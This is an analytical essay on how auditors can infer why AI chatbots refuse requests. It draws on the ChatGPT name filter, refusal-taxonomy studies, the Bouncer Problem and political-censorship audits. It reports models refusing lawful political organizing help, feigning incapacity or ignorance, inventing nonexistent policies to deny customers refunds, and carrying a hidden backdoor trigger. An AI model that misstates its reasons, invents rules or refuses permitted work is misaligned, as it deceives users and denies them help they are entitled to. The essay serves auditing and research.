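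OpenAI's statements did not settle the question. The company called the Mayer block a mistake, but it also said, in a statement that Mind Matters quotes, that ChatGPT sometimes withholds information about people "to protect their privacy". Neowin's *OpenAI finally reveals why ChatGPT won't say "David Mayer"* took the company's explanation to mean that the block had nothing to do with the GDPR or personal requests. A commenter in the forum thread thought OpenAI had indirectly confirmed that a deletion request was behind it. Both readings are compatible with OpenAI's admission that it had a tool that hides names.

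Benj Edwards of Ars Technica wrote that the reason for the errors was known, but Techdirt objected that he was speculating like everyone else. Edwards replied in the comments that OpenAI had created a hard-coded filter in April 2023, after a settlement with Hood, to stop ChatGPT from making up false information about people. He added that OpenAI knew of his reporting and had not disputed it. Edwards had strong evidence that the filter existed and a plausible account of how it began. But OpenAI's failure to dispute that account only weakly confirms it, and the account doesn't explain why Zittrain's and Faber's names were blocked. OpenAI could explain those with a record of when each name was added to the list, by whom and why.

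## What a refusal message says about its cause

ChatGPT's error message for "David Mayer" read "I'm unable to produce a response", although the cause was a filter that OpenAI had built. Vendors seldom confirm such filters to auditors, who may have only the wording of a refusal to start from. Two groups of researchers have developed detailed schemes for sorting refusals by reason, and one group's labels were far more consistent than the other's.

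### "Cannot" and "should not"

Von Recum and colleagues divide refusals into two families. In a "should not" refusal, a rule forbids the task. The rule may come from the developer's instructions or the law, protect intellectual property or privacy, or keep the model away from hazardous information or offensive content. In a "cannot" refusal, the model lacks something it needs to answer. It may be unable to draw a picture, lack the skill, or have no data on recent or obscure events. The user may have left out necessary context or asked about something that nobody knows or that never happened. This family also includes questions about the model's own tastes, such as its favorite color.

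That makes 14 reasons. The other two of the 16 published categories are "not a refusal" and an exception for tasks such as translating a user's own text.

The researchers collected 8,650 refusals from public datasets, more than half of them from a large collection of real chatbot conversations. OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested labels for each refusal, and one of eight people checked the labels. For 501 of the refusals, four people also chose labels independently, without seeing any suggestions.

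Those four agreed only moderately. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Each person's alpha against the majority's labels was between 0.50 and 0.61. All four chose the same category for just 27 percent of the refusals. The researchers deliberately picked unusual refusals for this test, so an ordinary batch would probably be easier to label.

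Part of the disagreement came from refusals that gave no reason, so the annotators had to infer one from the request. In the study's examples, "Sorry, I can't help with that" is the reply to a request for a whole book (which the developer had forbidden), a request for song lyrics, and a question about creating a dangerous virus. The labels differ only because the requests do. An auditor who labels refusals this way is recording a guess about which rule ought to apply, and can't then use the label as evidence that the rule did apply.

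Software did no better in 2024. The best language model tested, Mistral Large, matched the majority's label 52.1 percent of the time, and a much cheaper purpose-built classifier managed 52.5 percent. Guessing would have scored about 6 percent. Today's models would probably do better, but no model can identify a reason that the refusal message doesn't contain. The researchers also left the category for developers' instructions out of their classifier's training data, partly because public datasets rarely include system prompts. An auditor of a product like America.gov would most want to identify refusals in that category.

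Recognizing a refusal is much easier than identifying its cause. In *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Reuter and Schulze (2023) labeled 1,706 ChatGPT replies by hand and trained a classifier that distinguished refusals from answers with 96 percent accuracy. The classifier had only two labels, so its score isn't directly comparable with scores for identifying causes, but the gap is still large.

### Coding only the reason given

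*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of the guessing by coding only what the reply states, using four labels. A refusal is "bare" if it gives no reason, "capacity-based" if it claims an inability, "policy-based" if it cites the model's own rules, and "ethics-based" if it objects that the request is harmful, illegal or wrong. Coders ignore stock phrases such as "As an AI", so "As an AI, I cannot fulfill this request" counts as bare. If a reply gives several reasons, coders use the one closest to the words of refusal.

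The researchers sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models, counting versions with and without extended reasoning as separate models. The newest included GPT-5.3, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, all of which now have successors. Two of the researchers independently coded a sample of 100 replies, which contained 77 refusals, and agreed on the stated reason every time. GPT-5.5 matched the agreed human label for 72 of the 77 and then coded all 3,200 replies.

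Perfect agreement is less surprising given that there were only four labels, a rule for breaking ties, and a label for replies that gave no reason.

| Stated reason | Share of 2,461 refusals |
|---|---|
| Ethics | 70% |
| None | 23% |
| Policy | 6% |
| Incapacity | 1% |

Every request was harmful, so the 1 percent figure is weak evidence of how often ordinary products claim to be unable to do something. In another 2 percent of cases, a safety filter blocked the exchange and no model-written reply came back. Li and colleagues did not code these cases, although such blocks made up almost a tenth of the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20.

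GPT-4o gave no reason in 92 percent of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92 percent. The labels record only the stated reason, which may not be what caused the refusal, so the two models could still have refused for the same reason. Both had been through safety training, and the simplest explanation is that GPT-4o learned to refuse in a short formula and Claude Opus 4.6 learned to add an argument.

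The reason given in a refusal message may differ from the actual cause, partly because of the order in which a model produces its reply. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) points out that an ordinary chat model has to settle whether to refuse before it produces the first word, so any explanation comes after the decision. Developers can also train the refusal and the explanation separately. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares models trained on the statement of refusal alone, on the rationale alone and on both. A vendor may also have rules about how much to explain. If an outside filter blocks a request and the model has no record of it, the model can only write an explanation that sounds plausible. The same problem arises when someone asks a chatbot which model it is.

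Models that write out their reasoning before they answer are a partial exception. In four open models, Yamaguchi and colleagues found that whether the model refused or complied varied much less when they held a particular piece of reasoning fixed, so the reasoning helped decide the outcome. But closed products often show users only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it.

### Rules that sound like inability, and the reverse

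Li and colleagues describe a request to Zephyr, a small open model, for the code of a Trojan horse, a malicious program that looks like a legitimate app. Zephyr replied that it was "not capable of writing code" and then outlined how to make a Trojan horse. Models like this can usually write simple programs, so safety training explains the reply better than lack of skill does. Asking for a harmless program of about the same length would test this.

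*Refusal Steering* (2025) uses the term "feigned ignorance" for a related pattern, in which a model avoids a topic by claiming not to know well-established facts about it. Some refusals that von Recum and colleagues count as "cannot" may likewise be feigned incapacity. For example, a model that replies that it has no favorite color could have written "blue", but its developer may have trained it not to.

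Lee's chatbot responded that a function was "not available" when the subject was its own provider. Lee considered two more innocent explanations, a keyword filter and a lack of information. A keyword filter should have let paraphrases through, but they drew similar refusals. A lack of information doesn't fit well either, because the model speculated freely about other subjects without inside knowledge. Training or a filter based on meaning could still explain the refusals.

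The opposite mistake is to accept a stated rule as the cause of a refusal when the system couldn't have done the task anyway. In one of von Recum and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a news article by its link and gets the reply "Sorry, I can't bypass paywalls." They classify this as an intellectual property refusal. But a chatbot without a web browser couldn't have opened the article even if it were free, so lifting the rule would change nothing. They also discuss mixed cases, such as a request to a text-only model for a graphic image, where the rule and the incapacity are both real and either alone would prevent the image.

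A refusal sometimes cites a rule that doesn't exist. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a test in which 18 models played customer-service agents. Before each conversation, the researchers asked a neutral question to check that the model knew what the customer was owed, such as a refund to their card. The agent then received a private business reason to avoid paying, but no instruction to lie. Some models rarely made false claims, while others made them in several areas of business. Among the false claims the researchers sorted by type, invented policies were the most common type in five of the eight areas. In one illustration, the agent makes up a rule about opened packages to deny a refund.

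The test used simulated customers and measured denials of things they were owed, not refusals to answer. It still shows that a model can have the right answer and cite a nonexistent rule for withholding it. An auditor can at least ask where a cited rule is published and look it up.

### The bouncer problem

Demanding better explanations would not solve this. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) proved in *The Bouncer Problem* that a remote service can always give a false explanation for a single decision without the user being able to detect that it is false. They compare the service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin color but tells them it is because of their white shoes.

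In this model, a service takes a person's details, x = (xₗ, x_d), and returns a decision, y, which is either "enter" or "bounce". xₗ contains features the service can use openly, such as shoes, and x_d contains features whose use its operator wants to hide, such as skin color. The service's real rule, C, uses both. A legitimate rule would give the same decision whatever x_d was.

Someone turned away at the door and told it is because of their white shoes can check that the explanation is true of them. They can also see that it fits the decision, because they are still outside. They can't check whether everyone else in white shoes is kept out too.

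That gap lets the service lie safely. It makes its real decision, y = C(x), then constructs a stand-in rule, C′, which ignores the hidden features but gives the same decision for this one person. It explains C′ instead of C. "No white shoes" accurately describes C′ and passes both of the checks available to the customer.

A service can always find a legitimate-looking rule to cite in place of its real one, because the substitute has to match the real rule's decision for only one person. Every rule that ignores the hidden features has an opposite that also ignores them and reverses every decision. Exactly one rule in each pair gives the decision this person received. Half of all legitimate-looking rules could therefore serve as the substitute, so one explanation can never show that the service is honest.

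The lie becomes riskier with more customers, because the service builds a new stand-in for each of them and the stand-ins can conflict. In one example, where the hidden feature is age, a club turns away a 62-year-old in disguise and blames the disguise, but admits a 49-year-old in the same disguise. Le Merrer and Trédan call this an incoherent pair, meaning two people with the same open features but different decisions. Only a rule that uses the hidden features can produce such a pair, and it must produce at least one, since otherwise those features would never affect a decision.

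Finding a pair can take many attempts. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on data on 1,000 German bank customers to predict who was a credit risk. They treated employment, sex-and-status, age, and being a foreigner as the hidden features, and replaced customers' values for these with those of other customers. Changing all four at once altered the decision in 4.25 percent of cases, while changing only sex-and-status altered it in 0.27 percent.

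If each pair tested has a probability p of exposing the rule, the chance of finding nothing in n pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To reduce that chance to 1 percent, an auditor would need about 107 pairs at the higher rate and about 1,704 at the lower one. The paper gives 160 and 2,555 pairs for 99 percent confidence, but those figures match 99.9 percent. A service could notice someone sending hundreds of nearly identical applications and block them. Finding no pair that exposes the rule also wouldn't prove that the service was honest.

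Le Merrer and Trédan suggest that users could pool their observations. Pooling would help them find contradictions, but it wouldn't let them certify a service as honest. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) concludes that even a group of users can never guarantee that a model is trustworthy without access to the model itself.

### From the bouncer to a chatbot

A chatbot that writes free text breaks several of the proof's assumptions. The bouncer either lets someone in or keeps them out, but Reuter and Schulze found that ChatGPT's replies ran along a continuum. In 215 of them it answered a related but more acceptable question, and in 21 it disavowed an answer and then gave it. An auditor can still sort replies into "answered" and "not answered", but has to make some judgment calls.

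The proof also assumes that the same input always gets the same decision, so one contradictory pair would expose the bouncer. But a chatbot may refuse one question and answer its matched control by chance, so the auditor has to ask both many times and compare the refusal rates.

A chatbot has no fixed list of open and hidden features. The wording of the request, the earlier conversation and the user's account could all affect the reply, and changing one word can change several things at once.

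The hardest assumption to satisfy is that explanations are "logical", meaning that the stated decision follows whenever the stated reason applies. "No white shoes" applies to everyone in white shoes, so letting one of them in would contradict it, but "I can't assist with that request" covers only one request, so nothing can contradict it. Le Merrer and Trédan acknowledge that their method can't catch a service whose explanations aren't logical.

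Reuter and Schulze found that ChatGPT refused to tell a joke about women, on the ground that jokes derogatory to women or other groups are inappropriate, but told one about men. The replies seem inconsistent, since men are a group too, but OpenAI could have replied that the joke about men wasn't derogatory, and "derogatory" is vague enough to make that hard to refute. Repeating both requests would help show whether the difference was due to chance, but it wouldn't settle what counts as derogatory.

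The proof's pessimistic result applies to chatbots at least as strongly as to bouncers. Le Merrer and Trédan deliberately made lying difficult by requiring the service to give a complete explanation every time, and a chatbot has no such requirement. Without it, the encouraging result, that a false explanation must produce a contradiction somewhere, no longer holds. A chatbot's explanation can also be false without anyone intending to deceive, whereas the bouncer knows why he turned someone away.

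### Testing a stated reason

A product's own explanation for a refusal is still some evidence of the cause. A specific reason is more useful than a bare refusal, mainly because the auditor can use it to predict how the product should respond if the request changes.

| Stated reason | What to try | Result that would cast doubt on it |
|---|---|---|
| "I need your location" | Give the location | The refusal continues |
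| "My knowledge ends in 2023" | Ask about equally well-known events from the same later month | The chatbot describes them |
| "I'm not capable of writing code" | Ask for a harmless program of similar length | The chatbot writes it |
| "I can't bypass paywalls" | Link to a free article | The chatbot can't open that either |
| "My guidelines don't allow that" | Make a similar request that the same guideline should forbid | The chatbot complies |

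Any of these results would show that the stated reason is wrong or incomplete, without identifying the real one. If Zephyr wrote the harmless program, for example, a ban on malware would be the obvious explanation, but the auditor would have inferred that by comparing the two requests, not from anything Zephyr wrote about itself.

An explanation that fits the input badly can also reveal a hidden rule. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, studied language models that sort texts into categories and give a short summary to support each choice. The models had learned a hidden rule, or "backdoor", that assigned the attacker's chosen category to any text containing a secret trigger. Liu and Zou scored how closely each summary matched the words of the text and flagged those that matched unusually badly. The score detected the backdoor better than every other method they compared,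 and it needed only the model's outputs and 256 ordinary examples to set the threshold. It worked less well when the attacker had also trained the model to give convincing summaries, and a more elaborate check restored only some of the lost performance.

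## Political figures that language models will not describe

An auditor can learn little about why a model refused from the wording of one refusal, but can look for patterns across thousands of replies to the same request. In April 2025, Noels and colleagues did this with the replies of 14 language models to "Tell me about" followed by the name of a political figure.

Noels and colleagues took most of the replies from *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, a study by Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues of how favorably models portray 3,991 prominent people. That study was published in a journal in 2026. Noels and colleagues kept only the 2,371 people who were politicians, diplomats, military personnel, social activists or political scientists. The models came from the United States, France, Israel, China and Russia. Each received the request in whichever of the United Nations'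 six official languages it supported (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish).

The study collected 156,486 replies, and a separate language model classified each one by comparing it with a Wikipedia summary. Of these replies, 3.3 percent, or about 5,200, were refusals, and another 8.8 percent didn't match the person at all. The researchers set the mismatches aside as hallucinations because they thought a company was unlikely to steer its model into making things up.

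### Errors, canned replies and generated refusals

The researchers then divided the refusals into three types.

| Type of refusal | How to recognize it | Likely source | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | A moderation error arrives instead of a reply | A filter outside the model | DeepSeek and Gemini only |
| Canned | Identical text comes back for several different people | A prewritten message that a filter substitutes | GigaChat and YandexGPT, rarely Wenxiaoyan |
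| Generated | Any other reply that the sorting model labels a refusal | The model's own training | Every model, but especially YandexGPT, Qwen and Mistral |

GigaChat and YandexGPT are Russian, DeepSeek, Qwen and Wenxiaoyan are Chinese, and Mistral is French.

When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, YandexGPT replied that many sites had information on the topic and linked to a search page. A company could use a canned reply like this to avoid a subject or because its model has no useful answer, so the reply is better evidence of which part of the product produced it than of the company's motive.

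Generated refusals vary, and two of the published examples don't look like refusals to discuss politics. One is a Gemini reply that distinguishes two famous men named Michael Collins, an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut. The other is a Mistral reply about the limits of its training data, listed under "Clara Petei", a misspelling of Clara Petacci. The sorting model could therefore count a request for clarification, or a failure to recognize a misspelled name, as hard censorship, the researchers' term for an explicit refusal.

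Gemini refused much more often with the default filters on than with the optional ones off, mostly about people from the United States and other developed countries. But according to the list of models, the unfiltered replies came from Gemini Exp 1114 and the filtered ones from Gemini 1.5 Pro 002, so part of the difference could come from the models. The safety errors are still good evidence of a filter because they are explicitly labelled as blocks, though the size of the filter's effect is uncertain. Running one version under both settings would have measured it.

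### What the models left out

A model can also give an ordinary-looking answer that omits an awkward fact. To count omissions, researchers need to know what a complete answer would contain. There is no neutral list of facts for 2,371 political figures, so Noels and colleagues used the other models' answers as their standard.

The researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash read each description and judge whether it praised or accused the person under three sets of international norms, covering development goals, human rights, and crimes such as genocide and corruption. If at least 80 percent of the models that gave a valid description made the same accusation (at least 12 of 14, for example), the researchers expected the others to make it too. They counted missing accusations and missing praise as "soft censorship".

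For example, 310 people born in the "other developed countries" group had at least one accusation of a crime that met this standard in English. GPT-4o left out at least one such accusation for about 28 of them (9 percent).

The method works less well for China, where only nine of 57 people had an agreed accusation, so one omission changes a model's omission rate by 11 percentage points. The researchers also warn that using a mostly Western panel may overstate other models' omissions, because a "missing" fact could be one that Western models happen to agree on.

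Length also makes omissions hard to interpret, because a short biography has to leave something out. Claude, Wenxiaoyan and YandexGPT had high omission rates, but they also wrote the shortest descriptions, averaging 1,011 to 1,155 tokens, against 2,884 for DeepSeek. Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to describe Chinese figures but often omitted things about them, which could mean that its developer, Baidu, prefers omission to open refusal, or just that it prefers short answers. Asking the model about an omitted accusation would help, because an accurate answer would show that the model had the information.

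### Whether the models knew these people

The same doubt applies to refusals, because a model may decline to describe someone it has never heard of. Everyone on the study's list was well known enough to have a Wikipedia article in all six languages, and the researchers left out the smallest models, which often fail to recognize people. These precautions reduced the risk but didn't remove it, since mismatched descriptions were still more than twice as common as refusals.

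Other models could describe the same people, so the information was publicly available, but the model that refused may not have learned it. The pattern of refusals is better evidence that they were deliberate. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often about people born in China than about others, and the two Russian models refused most often about people born in Russia. A Russian company's model ought to know Russian politicians particularly well, so if ignorance caused the refusals, it should have refused less often about them.

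The Russian models also refused at very high rates in Russian, presumably their strongest language, so weak ability probably doesn't explain those refusals. But other differences between languages have no obvious political explanation. YandexGPT also refused often in Spanish, and Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek all refused most often in Arabic.

Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, in *There Is No War in Ba Sing Se*, found a similar effect in more than 700,000 replies from 15 models. Evasive replies and other soft moderation appeared in 14.3 percent of German contexts and 24.9 percent of Zulu ones. So many companies are unlikely to have stricter political rules for Zulu speakers. Weaker training in Zulu is a more plausible explanation, so a gap between languages is not enough to show censorship.

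Noels and colleagues acknowledge that some refusals may be benign, because the model states that it doesn't know the person. They add that it could have hallucinated instead, so refusing may itself show extra care around certain politicians. This argument is weak because developers train models to say when they lack information, and a model that does so about an unfamiliar senator is working as it should.

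The study mostly reports refusal rates for whole groups. Its data are public, so someone could make a stricter comparison by looking for individuals whom a model described correctly in one language and refused to describe in another. Each such case would be strong evidence that the model had the information.

### Ignorance inherited from censored text

A harder objection is that censorship can cause genuine ignorance. If Chinese censors remove most posts about a protest, a model trained on the remaining text may never learn about it. The model then has a capability gap caused by censorship, even though its developer wrote no rule about the protest.

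Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, call the effect of training on sanitized Chinese text "censorship bias". They built a classifier that distinguished sanitized from unsanitized Chinese text with 91 percent accuracy and used it to help examine models' output. They found evidence of the bias in every model they evaluated. American developers' models can acquire it too. Fortune (2026) reported on a *Nature* paper about Chinese media in a public training dataset, and noted that the evidence doesn't show Beijing deliberately manipulated American models.

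In the peer-reviewed study *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, asking each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the American models refused more than 2.8 percent of the time.

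If gaps in Chinese text were the main cause, the same model should refuse far less often in English, where information about dissidents is plentiful. Refusals did fall in English, but by much less than the difference between Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu conclude that training data may explain some of that difference, but not all of it.

That is reasonable but not decisive, because a model doesn't store information separately for each language. A company that trains mainly on Chinese text, or also filters its English text, could produce a model that lacks the information in both languages.

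Pan and Xu's other main test used 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as Xi Jinping, the Charity Law and George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The Chinese models behaved much more like the American ones on these questions, so they weren't simply bad at answering questions or reluctant to discuss anything Chinese. But Pan and Xu had checked that information on these subjects was available on Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine. Even a model trained entirely on censored text could be expected to know about them, so the test can't show whether the models were barred from discussing the more sensitive subjects or hadn't learned about them because of censorship. A better control would be subjects that Chinese websites rarely cover for harmless reasons, such as minor politicians in Peru. If the models tried to answer those questions but refused the ones about Chinese dissidents,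 lack of data would be a much weaker explanation.

The version of ChatGLM in the study predated August 15, 2023, when China's rules for generative AI took effect, and it refused much less often than the later Chinese models. Censors had been removing posts from the Chinese internet for many years by then, so ChatGLM's training data should have had many of the same gaps. This favors rules over missing data as the explanation for the later models' refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model, and its academic origins may also have made it more open.

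A wrong answer can come from either ignorance or avoidance. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Pan and Xu treat completely inaccurate replies as a sign of censorship, while Noels and colleagues would discard this one as a hallucination. The question had introduced Liu as a Nobel Peace Prize winner, so even a model that knew nothing else about him could have repeated that.

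A correct answer is much better evidence of what a model knows than a wrong one is. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen3 models often gave false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answered correctly, so they had at least some of the information. Auditors can look for such exceptions by asking repeatedly. If a model answers correctly 5 percent of the time, ten tries have a 40 percent chance of producing at least one correct answer (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and 100 tries have a 99.4 percent chance.

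Some products also display the model's reasoning. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) collected both the reasoning and the final answers from DeepSeek-R1 on 646 politically sensitive topics. If a fact appears in the reasoning but not in the answer, the model was able to produce it.

A model can also lack knowledge because of a rule about its training data. According to Pan and Xu, China's internet regulator reported in 2025 that BaiChuan had stopped using "questionable data sources" and adopted strict standards for collecting web pages. If a company deliberately removes articles about a protest before training, its model will really be unable to describe the protest. Someone outside the company would see the same ignorance whether the company removed the articles or a censor deleted them years earlier.

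### Taking the politics out of a prompt

Another way to look for political refusals is to remove the political part of a request and see whether the refusal disappears. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, tried this with 3,600 prompts based on censored tweets and on questions considered sensitive in China. They had GPT-4o extract each prompt's topics and put them into a neutral question, "Can you answer questions about [topics]?"

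They reasoned that the neutral question contains nothing harmful, so a model that still refuses is reacting to the topic. They called the refusal rate Rᵣ for the original prompts and R_c for the neutral questions, and calculated the proportion by which refusals fell as S = 1 − R_c/Rᵣ.

| Model | Refused original prompts | Refused neutral questions | Fall in refusals (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% | 97% |
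| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 4.8% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 26.7% | 58% |
| DeepSeek R1 (distilled version) | 25.8% | 11.8% | 54% |

Yadav and colleagues concluded that the last two models actively censor. For Llama 3.1 8B, the evidence is much weaker than the table suggests. This small model usually failed to understand the question, which is incapacity. Of its replies to the neutral questions, 87 percent were irrelevant or nonsensical, and the refusal rate leaves these out. Only 3.45 percent of all its replies were refusals, but the refusal rate is 26.7 percent because it is calculated from only the 13 percent of replies that made sense.

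The neutral question is easy to agree to, and a model that replies "yes" may still refuse the real question. The study also counts "I don't know" as a complete refusal, so it would count genuine ignorance of a topic as censorship. The rewriting removes the request's hostile or contentious framing but keeps its political topic, so it changes what the user wants as well as how sensitive the request is.

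The researchers also tried to erase the concept of politics from two models' internal representations, the numbers that encode a prompt as the model processes it. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate fell from 63 to 15 percent, which suggests that political content had been triggering many of its refusals. But the erasure may have damaged more than the intended concept, since the same procedure made a separate safety model stop working entirely. The procedure also requires access to the model's internals, so an outsider couldn't use it on a closed product.

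### Changing only the place

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, made a much smaller change to their prompts, varying only the city names and the word for the government. In each prompt, an ordinary citizen asks for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as writing about a pension reform or organizing a petition on it. The researchers wrote three versions of each request, set in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place.

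The prompts also varied in whether they asked for help organizing other people or only for help with writing or research, and in whether they supported or opposed the government. There were 216 political prompts across 18 topics, plus 12 nonpolitical controls. The September 2026 study tested them on ten models, four of them the Chinese systems Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6.

In English, the four Chinese models refused 86.1 percent of the requests set in China, 24.0 percent of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5 percent of those set in a fictional place. Kimi gave a user a practical plan for organizing a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it declined to help and pointed the user to officially approved channels.

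This comparison depends little on what the models know. Kimi could evidently plan a petition. The Chinese models usually didn't refuse such requests for invented towns, whose local law they can't have known, so knowing too little about Chinese law probably doesn't explain why Kimi wouldn't plan one in China. When the researchers reworded a separate set of political requests, the models also often answered ones they had at first refused.

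The Chinese models' refusals depended more on whether a request involved collective action than on whether it criticized the government. The models refused 59.7 percent of requests for help organizing others and 32.6 percent of requests that involved no organizing. They refused more than half of the organizing requests even when the purpose was to support the government. Organizing a nonpolitical event raised refusals by only eight percentage points, so the models weren't just avoiding group activities.

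The models also refused 42 percent of requests that criticized the government without organizing anyone. To test whether the models could tell criticism from mobilization, Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the prompts instead of acting on them. Three of the models correctly labeled political criticism as non-mobilizing 95.2 percent of the time. Doubao sometimes refused to classify prompts, but only those about political organizing in China, so its refusals seem to have depended on the subject rather than the task.

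When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, 23.0 percent of the political replies were deflections, such as directing the user to official channels or giving heavily qualified help, compared with 2.2 percent in English. An audit that counted only explicit refusals would miss many of the non-answers in Chinese. The gap between requests about China and requests about other countries was also about 42 points smaller in Chinese. Deflection explains only part of this difference between the languages, because some of it remained when the researchers counted deflections as non-answers. The Chinese figures are provisional because they come from two AI reviewers whose disagreements the team had not yet resolved.

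Comparing requests within each model was much more informative than comparing vendors. The researchers tested whether Chinese models were more selective than American ones about political requests in particular and found a difference of 18.4 points. Randomly reassigning the eight models to two groups produced a difference at least that large 24 percent of the time. The difference disappeared without GPT-4o and Gemini.

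Liu and colleagues reject the explanation that the models failed to understand the distinction between criticism and organizing, but they leave three others open. Developers may be taking precautions, because regulators are more likely to punish them for allowing too much than for refusing too much. Training the models to refuse other kinds of harmful requests may have led them to refuse political requests that look similar. Or the models may have learned the pattern from their training data, which includes state media. Precaution would be deliberate abstention, the spread of safety training would be closer to a mistake, and learning from training data might involve no decision by the developer.

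The refusals to help with pro-government organizing count somewhat against the last explanation, because state media would presumably portray rallies for the government favorably. Chinese regulation can't be the whole explanation, because the four American models in the study refused 22.9 percent of the requests set in China and none of those set in foreign democracies. These models may have picked up the pattern from Chinese text, or they may have learned to be cautious about helping people organize in places where organizing could get those people arrested.

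## Telling weak performance from inability

When Kimi declines to plan a petition, anyone can see the refusal. A bad answer is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the skill or may have it and not use it. In the summer of 2023, researchers disagreed about which was true of GPT-4, one of the two models then behind ChatGPT.

### The dispute over GPT-4

The versions in that dispute are long out of date, but they remain a good example of how easily a change in behavior can look like a lost ability. Many users thought GPT-4 had gotten worse since its release, and some believed OpenAI had degraded it to save computing costs, which the company denied. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. The latest edition of their paper gives these scores for GPT-4:

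| Task | What counted | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling prime from composite numbers | Correct answer | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy numbers", a digit puzzle | Exact count | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions | Direct answer | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion-poll questions | Giving an opinion | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Easy programming problems | Code that passed its tests as submitted | 52% | 10% |
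| Multi-step questions with Wikipedia search | Exact answer | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct answer | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Visual puzzles | Exact solution | about 25% | 27.4% |

GPT-3.5 often moved the other way, and its score on prime numbers rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent.

The programming score fell because of formatting. Chen and colleagues had asked for code only, but the June version surrounded its code with the marks that chat windows use to display code, so the program wouldn't run. When the researchers removed the extra text, the June version solved 70 percent of the problems, while the March version's score stayed at 52 percent. GPT-4 had gotten better at programming but worse at following the instruction to return only code.

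In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, their reply to the paper's first version, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) had objected that the programming test didn't check whether the code was correct. They also distinguished a model's capabilities from its behavior. A model acquires its capabilities in months of expensive initial training, while companies regularly adjust its behavior with cheaper fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can therefore stop a model from using an ability in response to a certain prompt, even though the model still has that ability.

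They also objected that the first version tested only prime numbers, so the right answer was always yes. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime and the June version called almost all of them composite. It seemed that both versions were guessing, and that their usual guess had changed but their ability had not.

The latest version of Chen and colleagues' paper uses 500 primes and 500 composites, and March GPT-4 still scores 84 percent. This need not contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, because the two teams used very different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues picked theirs at random between 1,000 and 20,000, where about 95 percent of composites have such a factor and more than half are even. A model could do well on that test by spotting even numbers and multiples of five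 and calling most of the rest prime.

The June version of GPT-4 called 98.7 percent of the numbers composite (the paper gives 99.7 because of an addition error), so it scored about what it would have by always answering "composite". It had also stopped writing out its working, although the prompt asked for it, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to four. Narayanan and Kapoor saw the same thing when they repeated the test.

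They concluded that there was no evidence GPT-4 had lost a capability, which is weaker than evidence that it had kept it. The June version's programs worked, which showed that it could still program. Showing that it could still identify prime numbers would have required a prompt that made it write out its working and get the answers right.

Some of the gains were misleading too. March GPT-4 scored 1.2 percent on the Wikipedia questions partly because it didn't use the format the surrounding software required. In one case it correctly found that two people were both Democrats, but the software returned the error "could not parse LLM Output". To an outside observer, the system would seem unable to answer the question.

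The drop in opinions was probably a training choice, since the June version replied that as an AI it had no personal opinions. Chen and colleagues also measured how much the answers varied by chance. Between March and June, 27 percent of GPT-3.5's opinions changed, but only 2.8 percent changed when they ran the March version twice, and 7.0 percent when they ran the June version twice.

Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very hard to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general. But models do change while keeping the same name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed.

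### Why one success outweighs many failures

If a model writes a program that passes its tests, it can write that program. A failed program may mean that the model lacks the skill, but the cause could also be the prompt, the format, bad luck, a server fault or a vendor's decision to weaken the answers.

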